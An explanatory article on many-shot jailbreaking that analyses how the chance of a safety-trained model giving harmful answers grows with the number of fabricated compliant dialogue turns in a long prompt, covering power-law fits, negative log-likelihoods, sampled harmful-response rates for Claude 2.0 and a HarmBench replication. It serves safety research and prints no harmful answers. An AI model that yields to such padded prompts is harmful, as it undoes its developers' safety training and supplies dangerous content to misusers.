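# How harmful responses scale with the number of demonstrations in a prompt, and what this means for long-context models

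## Demonstrations in the prompt, safety training and power laws

A large language model trained to refuse harmful requests becomes more likely to comply when its prompt contains examples of an assistant complying. Each example, called a shot, is a question followed by an answer that shows the behaviour. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with tens to hundreds of shots so that the model answers a final request it would otherwise refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) measured how the effect grows. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five shots and worked consistently with 256. The negative logarithm of the probability of the harmful answer fell along a power law. In the simplest power law of this kind, every doubling of the number of shots shrinks the quantity by the same proportion. Researchers can use the curve to estimate the effect of longer prompts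 from shorter ones, and to examine which part of the curve a safety measure changes.

### Tokens, context windows and in-context learning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) explains that in pre-training, a model learns to predict masked or future words in a huge amount of text. Chat assistants are based on predicting future words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software then picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers used to compute those probabilities from the text.

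A model's context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post for general readers, equates about 4,000 tokens with a long essay and a million with several long novels. The text in the window includes earlier turns of the conversation, as ordinary text, along with the user's latest message.

A model can also pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives an example prompt that starts with an instruction to translate English into French, pairs "sea otter" with "loutre de mer", and ends with "cheese" followed by a blank. The natural continuation is "fromage".

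*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) established the terms for the number of examples in a prompt when it tested GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt has several. More examples usually helped. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% in the few-shot setting. The experiments could not test larger numbers of examples because GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, which fit between 10 and 100 examples on a typical task.

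"Learning" may be too strong a word for what a model does with the demonstrations in its prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task afresh from the prompt or recognises one from training, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes in-context learning more modestly, as a form of pattern completion. That description probably fits harmful compliance better, because the demonstrations supply a way of responding, while any knowledge in the final answer has to come largely from the weights.

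### Safety training and the pull against it

A freshly pre-trained model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or harmless. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model requests with the answers they want, including refusals, and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces its own answers, and a second model, trained on people's judgements of which answers are better, scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to favour answers that score well, which makes harmful answers rarer because they score badly.

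Both methods make the harmful answer less likely, especially in situations like those seen in training, but neither removes the model's ability to produce it. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a model's output as a mixture of a harmful distribution with weight λ and a safe one with weight 1 − λ. Safety training lowers λ, but they argue that it cannot realistically reach exactly zero.

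A prompt full of compliant answers works against safety training. It statistically resembles text from the harmful part of the mixture, which would most plausibly continue with another compliant answer. Pre-training therefore makes the model more likely to continue the pattern, while safety training makes it more likely to refuse, and the outcome depends on how long the pattern has run. Anthropic reports that the model still tends to refuse after a handful of shots but complies after a very large number.

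This is awkward for developers because they want models to follow patterns. The same ability lets a customer show a model twenty correctly filed invoices and have it file the twenty-first the same way. If one mechanism produces both the harmful and the useful behavior, as Anil and colleagues suspect, training it away would also weaken the useful behavior.

### Probability, negative log-likelihood and the harmful-response rate

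Research on this subject relies on two measurements. The first is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability p that a model gives to a particular answer, or −ln p. An answer with a probability of 2% has an NLL of 3.9, compared with 0.69 at 50%, 0.01 at 99% and 0 at 100%. A lower NLL means a more likely answer, and halving the probability always adds 0.69.

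Anil and colleagues average this number over many final questions and many random draws of shots. Let q₁, a₁ and so on up to qₙ, aₙ stand for the questions and answers in the n shots, q\* for the final question and a\* for one particular harmful answer to it. Then

NLL(n) = E[ −ln P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*) ]

where E stands for the average and the vertical bar means "given". In most of their experiments the final question and answer come from the same collection as the shots.

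The NLL measures the probability of one exact answer, so it depends heavily on that answer's length. In a yes-or-no test, the harmful answer is a single word, and its probability is nearly the same as the probability that the model answers harmfully at all. For a long answer, the probabilities of all its tokens multiply, so their NLLs add up. If an answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each of them, in turn, a probability of 80%, the NLL of the whole answer is 44.6. That corresponds to a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰, even though the same model might comply in other words almost every time. NLLs from yes-or-no tests and from tests with long answers therefore aren't directly comparable.

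The second measurement avoids this problem. Researchers let the model generate answers, and a judge or an automatic classifier marks each one as harmful or not. The share marked harmful is the harmful-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. If a classifier flags 30 of 200 answers, the rate is 15%. This rate includes compliance in any wording and is closer to what a user would see, but it also includes any mistakes the judge or classifier makes.

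The sampled rate of harmful responses is also insensitive to changes when those responses are rare. Suppose the probability of a harmful response rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A test with 100 samples will most likely show no harmful responses either before or after the increase. If the response is a single fixed answer, its negative log-likelihood (NLL) drops clearly, from 9.2 to 6.9. Anil and colleagues chose log-probabilities for their scaling analysis because these show changes while success is still very rare.

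### The power law and its three parameters

The formula that Anil and colleagues fit to their measurements is

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of shots. The exponent α sets how fast the NLL falls as shots are added. The intercept C sets the height of the curve and reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is when there are few shots. K is the floor, which the NLL approaches as n grows without limit.

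The table uses invented numbers to illustrate each parameter's role. It sets C = 4 and α = 0.5, once without a floor and once with a floor of 1, and converts each NLL into the probability of a single answer.

| Shots | NLL, K = 0 | Probability | NLL, K = 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.8% | 5.00 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 13.5% | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.00 | 36.8% | 2.00 | 13.5% |
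| 64 | 0.50 | 60.7% | 1.50 | 22.3% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 77.9% | 1.25 | 28.7% |

Without a floor, each fourfold increase in shots halves the NLL, and the probability approaches 100%. Each halving requires more extra examples than the one before, from three when going from 1 to 4 shots to 192 for the last halving in the table. With a floor of 1, the probability can never exceed 36.8%, however long the prompt is.

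Researchers usually draw such data on a log-log plot, with the logarithm of n along the bottom and the logarithm of the NLL up the side. When K is 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln NLL = ln C − α·ln n

This is the equation of a straight line. Its slope is −α, and its height at one shot, where ln n is 0, is ln C. When K is above 0 the logarithm of the sum no longer splits into separate terms, and the slope at any point becomes

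−α · C·n^(−α) / (C·n^(−α) + K)

The fraction is the share of the NLL that lies above the floor. It shrinks as n grows, so the line flattens. In the table's second case, the slope is −0.4 at one shot and only −0.1 at 256. A straight line on such a plot is therefore evidence that any floor is small compared with the NLLs measured so far, but it cannot rule out a small floor that might become visible with longer prompts.

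The intercept and the exponent affect safety in very different ways. With K at 0, the number of shots needed to reduce the NLL to L is (C/L)^(1/α). In the first case above, an NLL of 0.5 takes 64 shots. Doubling C to 8 raises that to 256, while halving α to 0.25, with C back at 4, raises it to 4,096. With a higher intercept, an attack needs a longer prompt, but its length is still finite. To protect a model at every prompt length, a defence would have to reduce the exponent to zero while C is still high, or raise the floor K well above zero.

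The formula has no finite value at n = 0, so the intercept gives only a rough indication of how a model behaves without demonstrations. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues offer a "bounded" version, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, with an extra constant n_c that they fit to the data. This version equals C + K at zero shots and fits some of their measurements more closely, though an extra parameter makes a good fit easier to get.

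### From few shots to many

Versions of the technique with few demonstrations came first. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) included "few-shot hacking", the use of misleading examples, in a taxonomy of jailbreaks. Later that year, Wei and colleagues found that up to 20 demonstrations of compliance made several safety-trained models more likely to give harmful answers. Context windows limited how many demonstrations they could use. Three of the models they tested had windows of 4,096 tokens, enough for 10 or 15 demonstrations.

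Context windows then grew during 2023 from around 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million, according to Anil and colleagues. Their longest prompts of harmful requests and answers took nearly 70,000 tokens for up to 256 shots, or roughly 270 tokens a shot. At that rate, a 4,000-token window holds about 15 shots, which is about the same limit that the earlier experiments had reached. Nobody could have measured the curve into the hundreds of shots on models with windows that small.

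Anthropic published the finding on 2 April 2024, in a first version of the paper and the post for general readers. It had already briefed other AI developers and academic researchers in confidence, and Anil and colleagues describe a disclosure meeting with many model providers that also covered possible defences. Anthropic said it published because the method was simple, short versions of it were already in the literature, and others would probably have found it soon. The company also wanted help fixing the problem at a time when it did not think models yet posed truly catastrophic risks. A later version of the paper, with the same formula, appeared in the 2024 proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

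Users could not apply the plain form of the method in the chat products of the time, such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai, because these did not let them insert a ready-made dialogue history with answers attributed to the assistant. That required access to the API (application programming interface), through which a customer's own software sends text to a model.

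## Log-probability measurements and the fitted curve

Researchers can measure the NLL of a harmful answer without the model producing it. They put a prewritten answer after its question in the prompt and record the probability the model gives to each token in the answer. Anil and colleagues obtained every point on their NLL curves this way.

### From a shuffled list to a curve

The procedure starts with a long list of question-answer pairs in which every answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A program shuffles the list and takes a run of consecutive pairs, say the first 128, as one prompt. The model processes the whole prompt in a single forward pass, which gives a probability for every token. The program then adds up the negative log-likelihoods of the tokens in each answer, producing 128 totals.

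Each total corresponds to a different number of shots. A language model of this kind computes a token's probability only from the text before it, so the first answer has no demonstrations before it, the second has one and the last has 127. One pass over the 128 pairs therefore produces a curve, though a noisy one. Getting the same number of measurements from separate prompts, one for every length from 1 to 128 pairs, would require processing 8,256 pairs.

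To reduce the noise, the program repeats the measurement, each time starting one pair further down the list. The second prompt runs from pair 2 to pair 129, the third from pair 3 to pair 130, and so on. Averaging the results at each position over all the prompts gives NLL(n). Pair 100 is in position 100 in the first prompt, position 99 in the second, and position 1 in the hundredth. Most answers therefore contribute at many different shot counts, so one very long answer can't raise a single point on the curve without affecting others. Anil and colleagues describe this as accepting some bias in exchange for less variance, and note that the estimate would still reach the correct value with unlimited data.

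The overlap makes it harder to judge how precise the curve is. Neighbouring prompts share all but one of their pairs, so they are far from independent. The personality tests used 2,000 pairs for each trait, which is enough for only 15 non-overlapping prompts of 128 pairs. Errors at neighbouring shot counts also tend to go in the same direction, because they come from almost the same answers. A curve can therefore look very smooth and still be too high or have a slightly wrong slope.

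The advantage of this method is its sensitivity, because a forward pass gives the probability of a prepared answer directly, however small it is. On violent or hateful requests, at most 0.4% of Claude 2.0's sampled answers were harmful with up to 16 shots, but the NLL of the prepared harmful answers was already falling.

This measurement requires the developer to release log-probabilities. They were not available for Google DeepMind's models, so Anil and colleagues had to leave those models out of the comparison. This gap matters because the figure they cite for the longest context windows, 10 million tokens, comes from Google's report on Gemini 1.5.

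### The same shape across models, tasks and formats

Anil and colleagues compared models from different developers using yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits from a public dataset. They tested Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), and Mistral 7B (about 7 billion parameters). With enough shots, all five curves became straight lines on a log-log plot. Llama 2's curve stops early because its context window held only 4,096 tokens. Four other traits, including narcissism and Machiavellianism, also gave power laws.

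The vertical axis in the plot of the five models must cover about five orders of magnitude. At an NLL of 10, a model gives the psychopathic answer a probability of about 0.005%.

The study also tested Claude 2.0 on requests that a developer would want a model to refuse, in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The curves again followed power laws from 1 to 64 shots, with similar exponents even though the categories had little in common. The numbers are very different from those in the personality tests, however. The prepared answers are long, and their NLLs lie roughly between 400 and 560. A drop from 560 to 400 over 64 shots is a slope of only about −0.08 on the log-log plot.

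Six tasks unrelated to safety followed the same form. They covered trivia, logical reasoning, common sense, common misconceptions, ambiguous pronouns, and true-or-false claims about people and things. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that harmful compliance and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. They ran these tasks on the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned into Claude 2.0, so the comparison is also between a model without safety training and one with it. The comparison supports the claim that the curves share a shape, but it can't establish that they have the same exponent.

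Another experiment changed the speaker labels in the demonstrations by swapping the user's and assistant's labels, putting them in a different language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". The test used harmless questions with insulting replies. All three changes moved the intercept substantially but left the slope about the same. If that holds generally, blocking one format changes the number of shots an attack needs but not the rate at which further shots help. The evidence is fairly thin, though, because the NLLs lie at around 120 to 140 over 2 to 32 shots, and a modest difference between two slopes would be hard to see in that range.

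### Model size and two extended formulas

Anthropic also compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models needed fewer shots to reach a given NLL. On many tasks they also had larger exponents, so each doubling of the shots removed a larger share of their NLL. Anil and colleagues found this worrying because it suggests larger models could be more vulnerable unless developers find a remedy.

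At the short end, the lines straighten only after some number of shots. The bounded power law can follow that bend:

NLL(n) = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

The extra constant n_c is roughly the number of shots at which the curve starts to bend. The curve is nearly flat far below n_c and approximates an ordinary power law with coefficient C·n_c^α far above it. With C = 4, α = 0.5, n_c = 4 and no floor, the NLL is 4 at zero shots, 2.8 at 4 shots and 1 at 60 shots.

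Anil and colleagues fit this version to results on the psychopathy questions from four models of different sizes in an older Anthropic family. The formula described the curves well even at small n.

Their second extension adds the number of parameters in the model, N:

NLL(n, N) = C_n·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The first term is the bounded power law in the number of shots. The second has the same form in model size and replaces K. For any one model, the second term is a constant that sets a floor on the NLL, and this floor is lower for larger models. All six constants come from a single fit to every model size. Researchers can then choose an NLL and calculate how many more demonstrations a smaller model would need to reach it than a larger one.

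This double law fit the results well on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with models of up to 52 billion parameters. It did not hold for the psychopathy questions, the only safety-related set of the three, so the paper gives no example of the double law holding for an undesirable behaviour.

The double law is also in tension with the finding on exponents. In the double law, the exponent α_n is the same for every model size and only the floor changes, but in the Claude 2.0 comparison, the exponent grew with size. Part of the difference could arise because a floor flattens the line on a log-log plot. Suppose that two models both have C = 4 and α = 0.3, but the small one has a floor of 1 and the large one a floor of 0.2. At 16 shots, the slope is −0.19 for the small model and −0.27 for the large one. Someone who fitted straight lines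 would conclude that the larger model learns faster from its prompt, although the exponents are identical. The floor can't be the whole explanation if the double law fails on the psychopathy questions for some deeper reason, but a claim about exponents still depends on an accurate estimate of the floor.

### How well the data determine the floor

A floor matters most at numbers of demonstrations that nobody has tested yet. The next table compares two invented curves, one that approaches zero and one with a floor of 0.3, and converts each NLL into the probability of a single answer.

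| Shots | 4n^(−0.3) | 3.7n^(−0.364) + 0.3 | Difference | Probability, no floor | Probability, floor of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 2.64 | 2.53 | −4% | 7.1% | 7.9% |
| 16 | 1.74 | 1.65 | −5% | 17.5% | 19.2% |
| 64 | 1.15 | 1.11 | −3% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| 128 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +19% | 60.7% | 55.1% |
| 16,384 | 0.22 | 0.41 | +88% | 80.4% | 66.5% |
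| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | | 100% | 74.1% |

From 1 to 128 shots, the two curves never differ by more than about 5%. On a logarithmic axis that covers five orders of magnitude, a 5% gap takes up less than half a percent of the height, which is too small to see. Above 128 shots, their forecasts eventually differ a great deal. They are still fairly close at a probability of 50%, which the first curve reaches at about 345 shots and the second at about 473. The first reaches 70% at about 3,200 shots and the second at about 97,000. The first reaches 80% at about 15,000 shots, but the second never reaches that level.

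Choosing between two such curves requires either much longer prompts or errors well below 5% at every point. Anil and colleagues give no error bars. They explain that they were describing trends and that, with a fixed computing budget, showing the same trend on many datasets was more useful than one very precise result. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that the NLL keeps falling over the lengths they tested, since it did so on every kind of task. It doesn't resolve the question of the floor, which depends on small deviations from a straight line. They also state that K did not shift significantly during safety training, which is difficult to assess without knowing how precisely the fits determine K.

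Outsiders can only partly check this, because the study's code and most of its data and models are proprietary. But the personality questions and the weights of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B are public, so other researchers could repeat at least that part of the comparison.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports fitted floors more fully, though for a different problem. It measures how the error rate of probes, which are classifiers for unsafe content, changes with the number of labelled training examples and the size of the model. The paper gives each fitted floor with a bootstrap interval, calculated by refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data. The interval shows uncertainty that the best estimate alone leaves out. For detecting prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a model reads), the best estimate of the floor was zero, but under one of the two formulas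 the 90% interval reached up to 0.033.

For the yes-or-no questions, the uncertainty about K matters little. K is the curve's floor, so it can't be higher than the curve's lowest point. With more than 128 shots, the models gave the psychopathic answer almost every time, so any floor is too low to prevent such answers.

The exponent is harder to estimate for the misuse requests, because their NLLs remain in the hundreds. For example, a curve that falls from 560 at 1 shot to 400 at 64 shots has an exponent of 0.08 if there is no floor, and it passes through 473 at 8 shots. With a floor of 200, the exponent is 0.14 and the value at 8 shots is 468. The two curves differ by only 1% at 8 shots, but the second exponent is almost twice the first. It would therefore be unwise to read much into the exact exponents from these tests, or to compare them with those from yes-or-no questions.

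When the answers are long, the floor can also reflect ordinary variety in wording rather than refusals. Demonstrations can teach a model to comply, but they don't show which of the many possible wordings the researchers prepared. If a model always complied but its average NLL over a 200-token answer stayed at 1 per token however many shots it saw, the total would stay at 200. A high K is therefore reassuring about safety only when the measured answer captures the whole behaviour, as a "yes" or "no" does.

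### Other curves for the same data

The most direct comparison of formulas is in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested the plain power law, the bounded power law, a logistic curve, and a new curve derived from Bayes' theorem. The logistic curve is closely related to the bounded power law. It divides C by 1 + (n/n_c)^α rather than (1 + n/n_c)^α, so it also levels off at both ends.

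The first test used small models with 22 to 114 million parameters, trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each formula was fit to the beginning of a curve and checked on the rest. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average probability, averaged over five model sizes. In the last row, the fit and the check use the same data.

| Part of the curve used for the fit | Power law | Bounded power law | Logistic | Bayesian |
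|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 6.2% | 11.4% | 8.1% | 4.9% |
| First 10% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| First 20% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| First 50% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All of it | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.8% |

The choice of formula makes no practical difference when half of the curve is available for fitting. With only the first 5%, the bounded power law does worst, with more than twice the error of the Bayesian curve. Its additional constant helps it match the points used for fitting but makes its predictions beyond them less accurate. A good fit to results from short prompts is therefore a poor guide to which formula will best forecast a model's behaviour with long ones. The Bayesian curve's advantage is also narrow, since the plain power law was slightly more accurate at 10%.

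Arora and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They used 50 long prompts for each model and dataset, and discarded the last tenth of every context window because many models deteriorated there. The formulas' average errors ranged from 16.0% for the logistic curve to 16.8% for the plain power law, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant.

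The averages combine two very different results. On the psychopathy questions, the bounded power law had a smaller error than the plain one for six of the seven models. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, the errors were 1.0% and 1.8%, respectively. On a set of harmful requests, where the measured quantity was the probability of a fixed compliant opening, every formula fit poorly, with errors from 19% to 123% of the average probability. Some of this error probably comes from the error measure, which becomes very large when the average probability is small. Even so, the formulas were least reliable for compliance with harmful requests, the behaviour that matters most for safety.

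Based on results like these, Arora and colleagues argue that curves that level off at both ends describe real models better than the plain power law does, and that the simplified account of in-context learning offered to support the power law must therefore be incomplete. The yes-or-no results favor their view, but the overall comparison is too close to settle the question.

They calculated errors on probabilities, while Anil and colleagues judged straightness on a plot of log NLL. Both methods are valid, but they emphasise different parts of a curve, so a formula can do well on one and badly on the other. If a formula predicts an NLL of 0.02 and the true value is 0.01, the prediction is off by a factor of two on a log-log plot, but the predicted probability is 98% instead of 99%. When the answer is very rare, even a large error in the NLL hardly changes the probability, so a comparison on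 probabilities gives little weight to the early warning that made log-probabilities attractive.

A smooth power law averaged over a set of questions doesn't imply that any single question follows one. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) showed this for repeated attempts at the same problem, rather than for increasing numbers of shots. For each problem, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell exponentially with more attempts. Across all problems together, it fell as a power law because a few problems had extremely low success rates and dominated the tail.

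The same thing could in principle happen with demonstrations. The NLL of each harmful answer might fall exponentially, as C·e^(−λn), with a rate λ that differs from question to question. If λ follows a gamma distribution, a common distribution for positive quantities, with shape α and scale 1/n_c, the average over all questions is exactly C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α), the bounded power law without a floor. No one has shown that this happens, and Anil and colleagues present only averages. If it did, the NLL for many questions would fall much sooner than the average curve suggests, and the long tail would come from a few questions where it falls slowly. Curves for individual questions would settle the matter with little extra computation, because the forward passes already produce the necessary numbers.

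More recent papers use S-shaped curves. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives from the power law a formula in which the log-odds of a behaviour (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it occurs and the probability that it doesn't) grow in proportion to n^(1−α). Plotted against the logarithm of n, the probability then stays low over a long range before rising suddenly. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) fits a similar curve to a harmless task, inferring a graph's structure from the prompt, and adds an upper limit q on accuracy. For a one-word answer, this limit means the NLL cannot fall below −ln q.

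If these S-shaped curves have no upper limit, the NLL would shrink faster than any power law once the behaviour is more likely than not. The line on a log-log plot would then bend downwards instead of staying straight or flattening out, and reaching near-certainty would take fewer shots than a power law predicts.

Researchers can choose between such forecasts by fitting a formula to some of the data and testing it on the rest. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) did this with a logistic curve for sampled response rates. Anil and colleagues report no such test for the power law, for example fitting it to the data up to 32 shots and comparing its prediction with the NLL at 256.

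## Sampled harmful-response rates

The negative logarithm of the harmful-response rate can follow a power law, but the rate itself can't follow a rising one for long because it can't exceed 100%. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) curve therefore predicts how the rate will rise for one-word answers. It doesn't predict the rate for long answers, so researchers have to sample those and count the harmful ones.

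### From a power law to an S-shaped curve

The NLL is −ln P, so the probability is e^(−NLL). If the NLL follows the power law with K at 0, then

P(n) = exp(−C·n^(−α))

In the earlier example with C = 4 and α = 0.5, the probability rises from 1.8% at 1 shot to 78% at 256, following an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of n. The curve is steepest where P is 1/e, or about 37%, which it reaches at C^(1/α) shots (16 in this example). Around that point, doubling the shots adds nearly 13 percentage points, compared with 4 points between 1 and 2 shots and 6 between 256 and 512. An attack can therefore seem to start working abruptly even though the NLL falls by the same proportion with each doubling.

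The harmful-response rate does not follow a power law, because its slope on a log-log plot changes with the number of shots. Under the formula above, that slope is α times the NLL, so it falls from 2 at one shot to 0.25 at 64. The share of harmless answers, 1 − P, approximately follows a power law once it is small, when it is close to C·n^(−α). At 256 shots, the share is 0.22 and C·n^(−α) is 0.25. A floor K above 0 multiplies every probability by e^(−K), so the curve levels off at e^(−K) instead of at 100%.

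The conversion suits the yes-or-no personality questions, where the harmful answer is one word. When Anil and colleagues sampled answers to these questions, the harmful-answer rates rose to nearly 100% beyond 128 shots for psychopathy and four other traits. This is consistent with NLLs that have fallen almost to zero.

Even with one-word answers, the conversion assumes that the software picks answers in proportion to their probabilities. Most systems have a temperature setting that can make likelier tokens be chosen more often than that. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so the harmful answer to a yes-or-no question goes from never appearing to always appearing as its probability passes 50%.

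Averaging over questions causes a further gap. Suppose one question has an NLL of 0.1 and another has 7.9. The average NLL is 4, which converts to a probability of 1.8%, but the two probabilities are 90% and 0.04%, and their average is 45%. By Jensen's inequality, the average probability is always at least e^(−average NLL), so the conversion can underestimate it but never overestimate it. A low average NLL therefore guarantees a high rate of harmful answers, but the rate can also be high when the average NLL is high, because a few questions with extremely unlikely harmful answers can raise the average.

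### Why long answers break the conversion

On the misuse requests, the lowest average NLL of the prepared answers was about 400, at 64 shots, which converts to a probability of about 2 in 10^174. Yet 14% to 37% of Claude 2.0's sampled answers at 64 shots were harmful, depending on the category. NLLs on the insult test were also high, still above 100 at 32 shots, but Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of its answers after about 8 shots and in more than 90% after 256.

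The two measurements don't conflict, because they concern different events. For a single question, the NLL of a prepared harmful answer splits into two parts:

−ln P(this answer) = −ln P(complying) − ln P(this wording, given that the model complies)

The rate depends only on the first part. The second part is usually far larger for an answer of several hundred tokens, and it also falls as demonstrations are added. The demonstrations show the model how long the answers are, whether they use numbered lists and what tone they take. A model that copies these features gives the prepared answer a higher probability even if it is no more likely to comply.

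In the deception category, the harmful-response rate rose from 0.39% at 1 shot to 36.72% at 64 shots, which lowers −ln(rate) by 4.5. The NLLs of the prepared answers fell by tens of units over the same range, so most of that fall probably came from the wording rather than from greater compliance. This calculation is rough, because the logarithm of an average rate can hide questions on which compliance started out extremely unlikely.

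In the post for general readers, Anil and colleagues say that lower values on their NLL plot indicate more harmful responses. This is a reasonable guide for yes-or-no questions. With long answers, however, the NLL could keep falling after the rate of harmful responses had stopped rising, so a developer cannot tell from the plot alone how often the model complies.

### Claude 2.0's rates on misuse requests

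Anil and colleagues published these rates for Claude 2.0 on the four categories of misuse request.

| Category | 1 shot | 2 shots | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots | 32 shots | 64 shots | 128 shots | 205 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or hateful | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 0.00% | 3.91% | 13.67% | 28.91% | 39.06% |
| Deception | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.39% | 1.17% | 5.86% | 18.36% | 36.72% | 51.17% | 72.66% |
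| Discrimination | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.39% | 0.78% | 1.95% | 8.20% | 33.20% | 64.45% | 67.58% |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 11.72% | 31.25% | 39.84% | 57.42% |

All four rates stay near zero up to 8 shots and then rise quickly. At 205 shots, the model still gave harmless answers to between 27% and 61% of the requests. The paper's claim that the attack works "consistently" with 256 shots therefore fits the insult test better than these requests.

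Anil and colleagues also report no plateau in the harmful-response rate up to nearly 70,000 tokens. In three of the categories, the rate was clearly still rising, by 10 to 21 points between 128 and 205 shots. For discrimination it rose only 3 points, too little to tell whether it was still rising slowly or had leveled off.

Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/256. The paper mentions a subsample of 512 items per category, but if each rate came from 512 answers, about half of the rates should be odd multiples of 1/512. Each rate therefore almost certainly comes from 256 answers, so a rate of 0.39% means one harmful answer.

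The next table covers the deception category from 8 shots upwards. The counts, intervals, negative logarithms and slopes were calculated from the published rates and do not appear in the paper. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to show the range of true rates that a count could plausibly come from. Each slope is the fall in ln(−ln rate) from the row above, divided by the rise in ln n. If −ln(rate) followed a power law with no floor, every slope would equal α.

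| Shots | Harmful answers out of 256 | Rate | 95% interval | −ln(rate) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1.17% | 0.4–3.4% | 4.45 | |
| 16 | 15 | 5.86% | 3.6–9.4% | 2.84 | 0.65 |
| 32 | 47 | 18.36% | 14.1–23.6% | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 94 | 36.72% | 31.1–42.8% | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 128 | 131 | 51.17% | 45.1–57.2% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 205 | 186 | 72.66% | 66.9–77.8% | 0.32 | 1.57 |

The first four slopes are fairly similar and the last is about twice as large. Sampling error could explain much of that difference. A straight line fitted to all six points, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives α of about 0.76 and C of about 23. It predicts 56% at 128 shots and 67% at 205, where the measured rates were 51% and 73%, and it is within a percentage point of the other four measured rates. Gaps of this size are plausible with 256 answers per row.

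For deception, −ln(rate) is compatible with a power law between 8 and 205 shots. The exponent is very different from the slope of the published NLL curve for the prepared answers, which is at most about 0.08 on the same kinds of request. Using that slope as the speed at which compliance grows would be wrong by a factor of about ten.

The discrimination category is less regular. Its slope falls from 1.33 between 64 and 128 shots to 0.24 between 128 and 205, the opposite of the change in deception. Determining whether either change is real would require more answers and more prompt lengths above 100 shots.

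### Sampling error at low counts

Sampling error matters most at low shot counts. Three harmful answers out of 256 are compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 3.4%. Varying the 8-shot rate across that range while holding the 16-shot rate fixed changes the first slope from 0.96 to 0.25. A count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, and a count of one with a rate from 0.1% to 2.2%. In the violent category, the apparent fall from 0.39% at 8 shots to 0.00% at 16 is a difference of one answer.

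The test removes some of the noise from comparisons between prompt lengths by using the same final questions at every length. The program draws a full-length run of question-answer pairs and shortens it from the beginning, so a difference between two rows can't come from one row having easier questions. However, if the chosen questions happen to be easy or hard for the model, the whole curve shifts, and the intervals for single rows don't show whether the slopes are affected too.

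The deception rate was one answer in 256 at 1, 2 and 4 shots. The fitted curve predicts about 1 in 3,400 at 4 shots and below 1 in 10 billion at 1 shot. The rate may flatten at short lengths, as the bounded power law does. But the same final questions appear at each length, so one unusual question, or one kind of answer that the classifier misreads, could also produce all three results. One answer at each length is too little data to tell these explanations apart.

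### The HarmBench test

A separate part of the team, using its own code and somewhat different design choices, repeated the test on HarmBench, a public benchmark for comparing attacks on language models. They sent the benchmark's 200 standard requests to Claude 2.0 through Anthropic's public API. With 128 shots, the harmful-response rate was 31%. The best earlier method in the benchmark's results for that model had reached 2%.

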